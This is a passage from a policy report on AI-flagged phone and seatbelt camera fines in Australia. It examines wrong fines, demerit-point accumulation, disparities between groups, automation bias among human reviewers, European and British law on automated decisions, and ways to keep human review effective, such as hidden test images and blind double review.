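| Total | 1,842 |

The five groups add up to the total, so they don't overlap. Counts of suspensions can differ partly because they include different groups. There were 121 suspended drivers, or 132 including the 11 visitors who lost the right to drive in the state. Adding the 632 drivers on good-behaviour terms gives 764, but they don't belong in a count of suspensions because they could generally keep driving as long as they stayed out of further trouble.

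Officers at the Queensland Revenue Office had looked at the images and decided whether each showed an offence. If the minister is right, they did this properly. The mistake came later, when the system wrongly applied the rule on repeat offences, a step that the image review did not cover. Clearer photographs or more time would not have helped the officers prevent it, and neither complacency nor missing information on their part explains it.

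Bailey apologised, promised to reverse the extra points and ordered an independent review. By then the fault had lasted 22 months. Neither a second officer nor a check comparing the software's reading of a photograph with a person's would have found anything wrong in these cases. To find the mistake, someone had to recalculate the points on a driver's record from the regulations.

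## How wrong fines fall on drivers, and what the law promises them

Drivers often object to camera fines for different reasons. Some say they did nothing wrong, like the Dutch engineer who was fined while scratching his head. Others accept that the photograph is accurate but think the rule is too harsh, such as when a parent driving on a freeway is fined because a child slipped a seatbelt under one arm. Some critics also say that cameras penalise certain groups more than others.

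Only the engineer's complaint is about a reviewer's mistake. A more careful reviewer could have stopped his fine but would still have approved the parent's, because the belt was in the wrong place. A parliament can soften a harsh rule and an agency can move its cameras, but neither makes reviewers more accurate.

News coverage of Western Australia tends to mix these complaints together. Most of the state's best-known cases are about the rule rather than a misread photograph. They still show what a wrongly fined driver would face, because the notices, the penalty points and the appeal process are the same.

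### Why innocent drivers pay

A driver who receives a wrong fine has to decide whether contesting it is worth the trouble. Leaving penalty points aside, it makes financial sense only if

q × F > C

where q is the probability of winning, F is the fine and C is the cost of contesting it, including the driver's time. Seatbelt fines in Western Australia start at A$550, according to 4X4 Australia. A driver with a 60% chance of success, about the rate for reviews in the first six months, should give up if the dispute would cost more than A$330.

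An internal review in Western Australia is free, so the main burden on drivers is time and worry. Going to court is much more expensive. The Australian family who spent over A$6,000 defeating a fine of roughly A$1,200 would have saved money by paying it.

A driver with a clean record may accept a few penalty points to avoid a dispute. If more notices arrive, those points can decide whether the driver keeps their licence, and by then it may be too late to reopen the first case.

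About 6,500 drivers in Canberra had already paid seatbelt fines when the authorities discovered the legal defect described earlier. WhichCar reports that Access Canberra considers those cases "settled" and that the demerit points still apply. Drivers who paid promptly may therefore be worse off than those who did not pay.

Drivers can also lose evidence while the notice is in the post. Few innocent drivers can recall weeks later whether they were holding a wallet at a certain junction, because nothing memorable happened, and a dashcam may have recorded over the trip. The agency still has its photograph, but that image already misled the reviewer. The Los Angeles couple who waited for a garage door could dispute the city's video only because they had kept their own.

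### Points that accumulate before the first notice

A police officer who stops a driver warns and penalises them at the same moment. A driver caught on camera gets no warning until the first notice arrives. Until then they carry on as before, and the camera may record the same thing on every trip.

In April 2026, 9News' *Millions of Dollars in AI Camera Fines Wiped* described what happened to Steven Shaw, a father in Perth. Over two months, cameras on the freeway photographed his passenger four times with her seatbelt on incorrectly. As the driver, Shaw received more than A$2,000 in fines and 20 demerit points. For two or three weeks he didn't know whether he had lost his licence, and his wife did much of the driving. After a four-month dispute, the transport department withdrew every fine except the first, which he planned to contest in court.

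Drivers with a full licence in Western Australia generally face suspension at 12 points. A seatbelt offence normally brings four points, so three offences are enough, or two during holiday periods, when the state doubles the points. In *Drivers lose licences after AI road safety cameras detect passengers*, Kirk describes a mother, Janine, who received 16 points after cameras photographed her daughter twice in two days with the belt under her arm. Janine was the only earner in her family and expected to have to accept a good-behaviour period to keep driving.

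Another driver in Kirk's article, Tom, received seven fines for the same offence. He did not deny the offence, but argued that an officer would have stopped him the first time and he would then have changed his habit.

Wrong fines can accumulate in the same way if their cause persists. Suppose a driver's dark work jacket hides a correctly worn belt, and the software flags it every time the driver passes a fixed camera. The driver passes the camera 40 times in the four weeks before the first notice arrives, and reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the flags. If each decision is independent, the driver has an 87% chance of at least one wrong fine and about a one in three chance of three or more, which is enough for 12 points. These figures are invented, but they show how a fairly small error rate can threaten an innocent driver's licence.

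The state's waiver of some repeat fines deals with the delay, but a driver whose first fine was wrong still has to contest that fine.

### Passengers, children and disability

Many of Western Australia's seatbelt fines go to drivers because of a passenger's belt. Kirk also describes Lisa, a single mother who told ABC Perth that she had buckled her neurodivergent daughter in correctly before leaving home. During the drive, her daughter moved the belt under her arm without Lisa noticing. Lisa received a A$550 fine and eight points. She pointed out that the law doesn't distinguish between a parent who fails to restrain a child and one whose child moves the belt during the drive. Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker with a clean 20-year record, received four notices because of a client's seatbelt, according to *Prove it backlash over unfair Aus cameras*.

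If these accounts are accurate, the reviewers made no mistake. It is unclear, though, whether the driver's knowledge matters in law. The article on Figomnari calls the offence one of strict liability, meaning drivers can be penalised whatever they knew or intended. Yet the police have been dropping cases because they struggle to prove that drivers knew about their passengers' belts. Both could be right, because Australian law generally allows a defence of honest and reasonable mistake even for offences that require no intent. Once a driver raises that defence, the prosecution has to disprove it. In practice, this mainly helps drivers who are prepared to go to court.

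New South Wales has allowed slightly more for medical problems. NSW Legislation's *Road Transport Amendment (Automated Seatbelt Enforcement) Rule 2024* (2024) exempts drivers with passengers under 16 if they carry a medical certificate stating that the passenger should not wear the usual restraint. This helps families who know about the problem in advance, but it wouldn't help a driver whose healthy child wriggles out of a belt.

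The NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation and insurer, wants New South Wales to let drivers nominate an adult passenger to receive a seatbelt fine. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) reports that 40% of people in an NRMA survey wrongly believed that both driver and passenger would be fined, and 33% said they would still drive if a passenger older than 16 wasn't wearing a belt correctly.

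### The government's defence

The Western Australian government argues that the cameras save lives, that its procedure is fair, and that drivers had plenty of warning. The government's *Safety cameras* states that at least two independent human adjudicators review every potential offence before the state decides on a fine. It doesn't specify whether the second adjudicator can see the first one's answer.

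Reece Whitby, the road safety minister, said that drivers who felt wronged would get "a fair crack", according to Bunch. He also expressed some sympathy for drivers who have to watch the road and can't also watch a passenger. A government spokesman quoted by Kirk was firmer. He said that the driver remained responsible, and that children should sit in the back because it is safer and the cameras capture only the front seats. That advice is sensible for most families but of little use to a driver whose adult passenger has a disability.

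The eight-month warning period probably reached fewer people than its length suggests. The cameras detected more than 380,000 offences in that time, according to the WA Government, but the state sent only about 65,000 caution notices, roughly one for every six detections. Many drivers could have passed a camera while wearing a seatbelt incorrectly and received no notice until the fines began. The state has since given drivers another six-month caution period at new cameras on the Mitchell Freeway.

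The safety argument is stronger for some offences than for others. According to the WA Government, 20% of the people who died in crashes on the state's roads over five years were not wearing a seatbelt. Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group, which opposes the cameras, criticised the roughly 85,000 fines on 6PR, saying that 98% of people in the state comply with seatbelt law. Together, the two percentages support the government's case. If 2% of people account for 20% of deaths, they are about twelve times as likely to die in a crash as everyone else. The comparison is crude, since people who refuse to wear belts may also drive more dangerously.

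Taylor's complaint is mainly about people who are buckled in but let the sash slip while they pass a dummy to a baby or pick something up. The government's statistic covers people with no belt on, so it doesn't show how dangerous a brief slip is. In New South Wales, incorrectly worn belts account for 88% of camera-detected seatbelt fines.

The cameras' overall effect on deaths is also uncertain. Smy reports in *Privacy concerns raised over ‘unfair’ AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines* that deaths on Queensland's roads rose 9% to 302 in 2024 despite record fines. A single year's change can't show whether the cameras work, because it doesn't show how many people would have died without them.

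Whitby has said that the Road Safety Commissioner's review of the state's fines will not be complete until 2027.

### Do some groups receive more wrong fines?

A group of drivers can have more uncorrected wrong fines because its members pass more cameras, the software wrongly flags them more often, reviewers approve more of those flags, or its members appeal less often. These differences multiply, so a group that is 20% worse off in all four respects has about twice as many uncorrected wrong fines as other drivers (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

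Camera location is the best studied of the four, though the research covers older types of camera. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica analysed millions of speed-camera and red-light tickets in Chicago. From 2015 to 2019, households in majority Black and Hispanic ZIP codes received tickets at about twice the rate of households in white areas. The analysis compared neighbourhoods, so it couldn't establish whether the cause was camera placement, road design, or how people drove.

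*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu et al., 2024) used location data to estimate who was driving on Chicago's streets. Where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of speed-camera tickets but about 70% of police stops. Camera tickets therefore matched the racial mix of drivers much more closely than police stops did. The two findings are compatible because a camera can treat every passing driver alike and still be on a road that one group uses more. Neither study measured how many tickets were wrong.

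Western Australia chooses camera sites using crash and speed data and information from the police and the roads agency. Four of its eight camera trailers operate around Perth and four around the regional towns of Albany and Geraldton, although about four-fifths of the population lives in Perth. Drivers near those towns may therefore pass a trailer more often than drivers in the city. The government's reason is that more than 60% of the state's road deaths in 2024 were in regional areas.

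Much less is known about whether the software makes more mistakes with some people than with others. A dark belt is hard to see against dark clothing, and glare or poor light can hide its edge. People who wear dark uniforms or drive at night could therefore receive more wrong seatbelt flags. So could people whose loose garments cover the shoulder strap, which might include more members of some religious groups than others.

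Skin colour could also affect how often the cameras are wrong. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found that software detected lighter-skinned pedestrians more accurately, and that time of day did not explain the difference. The finding may not apply to cameras that look inside cars, because they look for a phone in a hand rather than a person in a street and may use different lighting. No agency or researcher appears to have published error rates for these cameras by skin colour, clothing or sex.

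An agency could measure how error rates differ between groups by having volunteers with different skin tones and clothes drive past a camera, with and without phones and seat belts. It could then compare the share of each group that the software wrongly flags and the share of those flags that reviewers approve. Records of real fines aren't enough on their own, because a group with more fines may have committed more offences.

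There also seem to be no published figures on who challenges in-cabin camera fines. Unequal access to appeals could leave some groups with more wrong fines even if reviewers treated everyone alike. Suppose reviewers wrongly fine 1,000 drivers in each of two suburbs, and 60% of challenges succeed. If 30% of the fined drivers in the first suburb challenge and 10% in the second do, 820 wrong fines will stand in the first and 940 in the second. An agency that counted only withdrawn fines would find three times as many in the first suburb and might conclude that its cameras were less accurate there. People who read English poorly, work long shifts or distrust the authorities may find it harder to appeal, but the size of the effect is unknown.

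### Whether people correct biased advice

Governments often present human review as a protection against discriminatory software. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair.

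The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

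This evidence comes from hiring and lending, so it applies to road enforcement only by analogy. Reasonable people can disagree about which job candidate is better, but a traffic reviewer's question, such as whether an object is a phone, has a correct answer. The reviewer also sees a cropped image with little personal information, though skin, clothing and apparent sex may still be visible.

In one respect, traffic reviewers are in a worse position to correct bias, because they judge one photograph at a time. Someone has to compare totals across groups to notice that the software flags dark clothing too often. Even very good reviewers would not remove the disparity. If the software produced 10,000 wrong flags for one group and 20,000 for another of the same size, and reviewers stopped 99% in both, the first group would still receive 100 wrong fines and the second 200.

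### What European and British law requires

European law gives drivers some protection against decisions that no person has really made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A fine has legal effects. The right has exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

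The right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would mean little if one click by a reviewer were enough to make a decision human. Guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 therefore requires meaningful oversight, more than a "token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data. An officer who approves flags without looking at them would fail this test, and a diligent officer with no power to reject a flag might fail it too.

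In 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A driver could argue by analogy that a camera flag is itself an automated decision. That would be difficult where reviewers reject nineteen flags in twenty, as they do in Queensland and Victoria, but easier against an agency whose reviewers approved almost everything the software sent them.

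A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies when police or prosecutors deal with criminal offences. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and gives people at least the right to have a human intervene. It is not always obvious whether the GDPR or the directive covers a traffic fine, because countries classify minor offences differently and give the work to different agencies. In 2021, for instance, the EU's highest court applied the GDPR to a Latvian road agency's disclosure of drivers' penalty points.

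Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act has similar provisions for the police.

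If a human check fails the British test, the decision counts as fully automated. The Act generally allows such decisions, except for some that use sensitive data, as long as people have safeguards. These include information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. If a court found that reviewers were merely rubber-stamping speeding cases, the agency would not necessarily have to stop the practice. It might only have to offer a proper review afterwards, and drivers would have to ask for it.

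None of these laws sets a minimum review time per photograph or a maximum share of wrong flags that reviewers may approve. They also do not apply to fines in Australia or the United States. Queensland separately requires a human officer to adjudicate.

### Does the EU AI Act cover traffic cameras?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with the problem and mentions automation bias by name. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the article requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

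Briefing reviewers on automation bias, as the Act seems to expect, might not make them much better at catching wrong flags. The students in the cockpit experiment followed most of the wrong instructions despite a warning that the aid could be wrong. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which might do more good.

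Article 14 applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and phone and seatbelt cameras probably don't in most cases. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention traffic fines. It includes safety components used to manage road traffic, but a camera that gathers evidence for fines isn't obviously one. It also includes certain law enforcement tools, such as those that evaluate the reliability of evidence or profile people during criminal investigations. A phone-detection camera produces evidence about a single moment and doesn't assess anyone's character or past behaviour.

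A lawyer could argue otherwise, particularly where a traffic offence counts as a crime and the software's confidence score influences how officers treat the photograph. But some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk rules if they only do a narrow or preparatory task and do not profile people. An agency would probably say that sorting photographs for a human reviewer is such a task. No court appears to have settled the question.

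The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Drivers in Europe who receive a wrong fine today must therefore rely on data protection law and the ordinary right to appeal.

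### Who has to prove what in New South Wales

In a criminal case, the prosecution normally has to prove every part of the charge. In 2019, before its phone cameras started issuing fines, the New South Wales government proposed a bill that would have required courts to presume that an object photographed by a camera in a driver's hand was a phone, unless the driver proved that it wasn't.

A NSW parliamentary committee objected in *Legislation Review Digest No. 6* (2019) that the bill reversed the burden of proof and intruded on the presumption of innocence. The driver would have had to show on the balance of probabilities, perhaps months later, that the object was something else, such as a wallet. If a blurred photograph made it 60% likely that the object was a phone, a court should acquit under the ordinary rule, because 60% falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the bill,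 the court would have convicted a driver who had no further evidence.

According to The House in Review's *In the House Wednesday 20 November 2019* (2019), the opposition supported the bill but questioned whether there was enough evidence to justify the presumption, which the Greens wanted to remove. The upper house agreed to the bill in principle but put off the amendments until the following year.

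The presumption appears never to have become law, although some law firms' websites describe it as if it had. NSW Legislation's *Road Transport Act 2013 No 18* (2013) lists the amendments to the state's main traffic law up to November 2024, and the 2019 bill is not among them. The prosecution therefore still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the driver was holding a phone or otherwise using it illegally, which it failed to do in the Pacific Motorway case described earlier.

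Other rules make the prosecution's work easier. Section 139A of the Act, reproduced in AustLII's *Road Transport Act 2013* (2013), lets a court admit a traffic-camera photograph as evidence of a phone or seatbelt offence even if the camera was approved only for other offences. A mistake like the one in Canberra, where the paperwork mentioned phones but not seatbelts, would therefore probably do less damage in New South Wales. But the section doesn't require the court to accept the reviewer's interpretation of the photograph.

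The registered operator also has to deal with the notice, even if someone else was driving. An operator who doesn't name the driver may be held responsible for the offence. NSW Parliament's *Road Transport Legislation Amendment (Automated Seatbelt Enforcement) Bill 2023* extended camera enforcement to the driver's duty to make sure passengers wear their seatbelts properly.

These protections help only drivers who insist on a hearing. If a driver pays, the prosecution never has to prove its case, so for most fines only the reviewer ever judges whether the driver is guilty.

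### Can a required human check make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that policies requiring or encouraging people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 of these policies and found that most rely on people to do things that, according to research, they do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong.

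Green believes that requiring human oversight by law is harmful as well as ineffective, because it legitimises flawed systems. An agency can answer concerns about its software by pointing to the person who checks it, and so adopt a system that the public would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer, who may have had little power to prevent the mistake. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

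Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives could then examine that justification and approve or reject it.

Road enforcement gives his argument some support. Agencies and contractors, including those in Baltimore and Queensland, have defended their cameras by citing human review, without publishing how often that review fails.

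But records from Queensland, Victoria and Roseville show that reviewers do stop many flags. Checking phone photographs is also easier than the work of many of the officials Green discusses, such as judges who must decide whether a risk score is right about a defendant's future. Green could fairly reply that the number of flags reviewers reject doesn't measure how many wrong ones they approve.

Another objection is that using the software without human review might be worse. New South Wales would have issued thousands more seatbelt fines in a year without that check. This is a good argument for keeping reviewers, and Green doesn't propose that agencies use the software without them. He wants agencies to prove that the combination works before they use it.

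Gaube and colleagues offer a more constructive response. They define effective oversight as oversight that leads to fewer and less serious harms, and say it often needs several layers. Someone should check each output, and others should look for patterns across many cases and have the power to retrain or redesign the system. On this view, oversight can still work when a reviewer approves a wrong flag, provided someone else finds the pattern and corrects it. Green would probably agree with much of this but still want evidence first.

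The main drawback of his proposal is delay. If a camera program prevents deaths, each month spent testing the reviewers could lead to more deaths. This objection is weaker in road enforcement than it might be elsewhere, because an agency could test its reviewers during the warning period, when the cameras are already running and a wrong flag costs the driver nothing. Western Australia's warning period lasted eight months, far longer than such a test would take.

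## Measures that keep the human check working

Agencies have several ways to help reviewers catch wrong flags, but nobody appears to have published a trial of any of them on traffic reviewers. The evidence comes from airports, hospitals and laboratories, and may not apply well to traffic review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while several of the other nine used online workers who had no stake in the answers. Traffic reviewers may therefore be less biased than laboratory results suggest, and an agency should measure bias in its own reviewers before it pays to change how they work.

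### Hidden test images

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons that almost never appear. To help officers spot them, many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags. Many countries require it, and it also helps identify officers who miss too many threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

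A traffic agency could do something similar with different test images. Airport screeners rarely see a weapon, but what reviewers at Queensland's Revenue Office rarely see is an innocent driver, so most of their test images should show innocent drivers, such as someone holding a wallet or wearing a dark seatbelt over a dark shirt. The contractor's reviewers reject most flags, so they would also need plenty of test images of real offences.

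The system would insert test images that reviewers should reject into the queue at random, with invented registration details so that they looked like ordinary cases. If a reviewer approved one, the system would record the mistake and stop the case before anyone printed a notice. It could also tell the reviewer, who may otherwise never learn of such errors.

If an agency hides 200 images of innocent drivers among one reviewer's cases and the reviewer approves 10, the wrong-approval rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 9%.

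The agency could use a figure like this to estimate how many wrong fines it issues. If H is the share of real offences that an office approves and F is the share of wrong flags it approves, then the share of its cases that are wrong flags is

(H − pass rate) / (H − F)

If the Revenue Office's two-officer check had approved 5% of the test images of innocent drivers and 95% of those showing offences, its pass rate of about 83% would imply that about 13% of its 137,000 cases in 2024 were wrong flags and that about 900 drivers received wrong fines. Using 2% and 9% instead of 5% gives a range of about 350 to 1,700 wrong fines. The calculation ignores cases that failed because of an exemption or another obstacle unrelated to the photograph. The estimate also depends on the share of real offences that officers approve. If that share were only 90%, the estimate would fall to about 560, so the agency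 has to include some offences among the test images to measure it.

If eight of the ten mistakes involved wallets, the agency would know what to cover in training and what to ask the software supplier to fix. It could hold back the reviewer's latest approvals for a second look, and repeat the test after each software update. It should be slower to discipline anyone. A colleague who approved 20 of the 200 images would have made twice as many mistakes, but two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much by chance about 6% of the time.

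Checking 200 test images at 30 seconds each takes an officer only 100 minutes, but the test may take months to finish. If test images make up 2% of the queue, an officer who handles 500 cases a week will see 10 of them a week and need 20 weeks to reach 200. Twenty such officers would together see 200 in one week, which is enough for a rough office average.

Test images can fail to measure reviewers' normal performance if reviewers recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes have visible flaws or appear in implausible scenes, which could make the system less effective. A traffic reviewer who spots a test will take extra care over it, so the result will overstate their usual accuracy. Test images that are easier to judge than the software's real mistakes will also inflate the result. Photographs of volunteers taken by the agency's own cameras would look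 realistic, and the agency would know the correct answers.

### Judging before seeing the software's answer

People may be less likely to adopt a machine's mistakes if they have to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar designs, such as making people wait for the advice. Their 199 online participants tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time.

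| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI advice with an explanation | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The designs that made people think first reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%, without lowering overall accuracy. When the advice was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Participants also rated these designs as more complex than advice with an explanation (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale).

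Later tests of having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice have had mixed results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged three criminal cases, and the advice on the last one was wrong. On that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the advice and could confirm or change their answers. Only 43% of them were right at that point, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. An agency should therefore treat the reviewer's first answer as the decision, because much of the benefit may disappear if reviewers can revise it.

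Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a more lasting benefit among trainee teachers in China. When the advice was misleading, those who had judged for themselves before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer, enough, for example, to raise a 40% success rate to about 56%. When the advice was good, the groups did not clearly differ. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

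Every image in a traffic queue is already flagged, so an agency that wanted reviewers to judge images before seeing the system's verdict would have to mix in unflagged images and hide which were which. This would also lower the share of images that show offences, which should make reviewers less ready to approve doubtful images. For instance, adding 1,000 unflagged images to 1,000 flagged ones with 830 real offences would cut that share from 83% to about 42%.

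This remedy doubles the work in that example, and the agency would have to keep photographs that the cameras now delete, showing people whom nobody suspects of anything. It could also fail because most unflagged photographs presumably show a driver with both hands on the wheel and a belt in plain view. Reviewers could learn to dismiss those at a glance and treat everything else as flagged. Images that the software came close to flagging would work better, and they would also reveal some of the offences it missed.

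### Blind double review

In blind double review, two people judge each image without seeing each other's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. Victoria's contractor already works in roughly this way, with two reviewers and a team leader. The toll-technology company ViaPlus advertises "double blind review" of its images, so the software evidently exists, though the two "processes" that do the reviewing may not both be people.

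The rule for handling disagreements matters as much as having a second reviewer. The table assumes that each reviewer approves 10% of wrong flags and 90% of real offences, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Wrong flags approved | Real offences approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 90% |
| Two reviewers must both approve | 1% | 81% |
| Two reviewers, with a third settling disagreements | 2.8% | 97.2% |
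| The flag counts as one vote, and a second reviewer is called only if the first rejects it | 19% | 99% |

The last rule is a version of one that has done well in research. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used data from earlier experiments to simulate a system in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. Across ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos, the system was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

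Bringing in a second reviewer to break ties between the first reviewer and the AI could leave innocent drivers worse off. When the AI was wrong, this system was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who had AI advice. The second reviewer rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had already reached the right answer kept to it 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice. In traffic enforcement, the software has already flagged every case in the review queue as an offence, so the second reviewer would only reconsider drivers whom the first had cleared.

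Two human votes are safer, and Queensland already pays for two officers per case, so hiding the first officer's answer from the second would cost little. On the table's figures, the two would disagree in about 18% of cases, which would give a third person around 68 extra cases a day. Berger and colleagues found larger gains when the tie-breaker was a strong performer, so an agency could give that job to the people who do best on hidden test images. Blind review still fails when every reviewer misreads the same object.

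### Rejecting doubtful images

An agency could avoid using a third reviewer by treating disagreement between the first two as doubt and rejecting the case. It could also give each reviewer three buttons, labelled "offence", "no offence" and "can't tell", and issue a fine only for "offence".

A stricter standard for approving flags also lets more offenders go free. Suppose the imaginary reviewer described earlier has a d′ of 2 and a queue in which 80% of flags show offences. If the reviewer switches from trying to be right as often as possible to treating a wrong approval as ten times as bad as a missed offence, each 1,000 cases will include about 60 fewer wrong approvals and about 200 more missed offences. Letting about three offenders go for each innocent driver spared seems reasonable when the penalty is a fine, though a government that thinks the cameras save lives may disagree.

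No experiment seems to have tested such a rule on traffic images. It would probably help most with images that reviewers find unclear, but it would do little for a reviewer who has misread a wallet as a phone and feels sure of it. The rule could also fail if its wording is vague, because reviewers will differ about what counts as doubtful. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards and feedback on past outcomes. For phone cases, a standard might require the reviewer to point to a visible feature that a wallet would not have, such as a lit screen or a camera lens.

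### Limits on pace and shift length

The evidence for any particular limit on reviewers' pace or hours is weak. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that people reading mammograms mostly got better as a session went on. It suggests that they avoided the usual decline partly because the image stays in view and the reader decides how long to look. A study of 22 baggage screeners who also controlled their own timing found limited evidence of a decline. Traffic reviewers look at still images too, so a long session may hurt their performance less than research on radar operators would suggest, unless a quota sets their pace.

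There is no standard interval between breaks for agencies to adopt. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on controllers' shifts, describes the findings on how long people can work without a break as apparently contradictory. An agency could work out its own interval by comparing how well reviewers do on hidden test images in the first and last hours of a shift.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, found an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure may have made the resulting errors worse. It did not make the bias more common, though there were too few cases to be sure.

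Longer reviews are more practical at the later stage, in the Revenue Office. Spending thirty extra seconds on each of its 375 daily cases would add about three hours a day for each of the two checks. At the contractor, ten extra seconds on each of about 7,400 decisions would add more than 20 hours a day. A minimum viewing time can also fail because a reviewer can look away until the button unlocks. It would achieve little if managers kept rewarding speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can favour quick acceptance over careful checking.

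### Practice on the software's mistakes

General warnings have a poor record, as the cockpit experiment showed. More recently, however, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in three experiments set in a medical context that warnings made people less likely to absorb an AI's bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias at the United States Military Academy than among the general public, and attributes this to training. But the academy also selects its cadets, and they differ from the public in many other ways.

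Practice with images has better support. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have found that baggage screeners need computer-based training to reach and maintain a high detection rate, and international rules require refresher courses. That training teaches screeners to find weapons, but traffic reviewers mainly need practice at recognising when the software is wrong.

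A traffic agency could have reviewers judge 50 test images a month and show them the correct answer after each. The images would mix the software's recent wrong flags with real offences, because a set made up only of wrong flags could teach reviewers to reject everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of how a system performs among the possible remedies for automation bias, and these sessions would show reviewers what the current version gets wrong. Each session would take less than an hour. The agency would first have to stop deleting every rejected image, and the exercise would go out of date with each software update.

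Reviewers might also benefit from short periods without the software. In an experiment Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. After about 40 minutes, some participants monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes, then handed the task back to the system. They then noticed significantly more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over.

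The equivalent for a traffic reviewer would be to spend ten minutes per shift checking an unlabeled mix of flagged and unflagged images. That would take far less work than mixing the whole queue. But reviewers who only look at photographs may gain less than the people in the simulator, who had other tasks competing for their attention.

### The case for more automation

All of these measures make sense only if the human check is worth keeping. In the Road Safety Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), Neville Taylor, then Victoria's independent overseer of road cameras, gave reasons for relying on people less. Over two years, he had learned of several incidents in which human error forced the authorities to withdraw fines. He also found that officials had dropped plans to automate some steps, so people still had to do parts of the accuracy testing and verification by hand. He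 made progress on automation one of his work program's three priorities. An investigation in 2017–18 had already recommended more automation, according to the Commissioner's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024).

Taylor did not say how many fines were involved or that anyone had misread a photograph, so the mistakes may have been clerical. His report covers speed and red-light cameras as well as phone and seatbelt cameras, so it can't show that software judges phone images better than people do.

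Another drawback of relying on people is that industrial action can disrupt enforcement. Victoria Police held back many camera fines during such action between September 2024 and January 2025, and 266,958 notices never went out.

Automation is good at preventing slips in work that follows fixed rules, because software doesn't get tired or miscopy dates. It can check that a camera's certificate is current, that a warning period has ended, or that nobody has submitted the same file twice, a mistake Baltimore's contractor made. But when a rule itself is wrong, software applies it to everyone, as happened with the faulty kerb map in New York and the double demerit points in Queensland.

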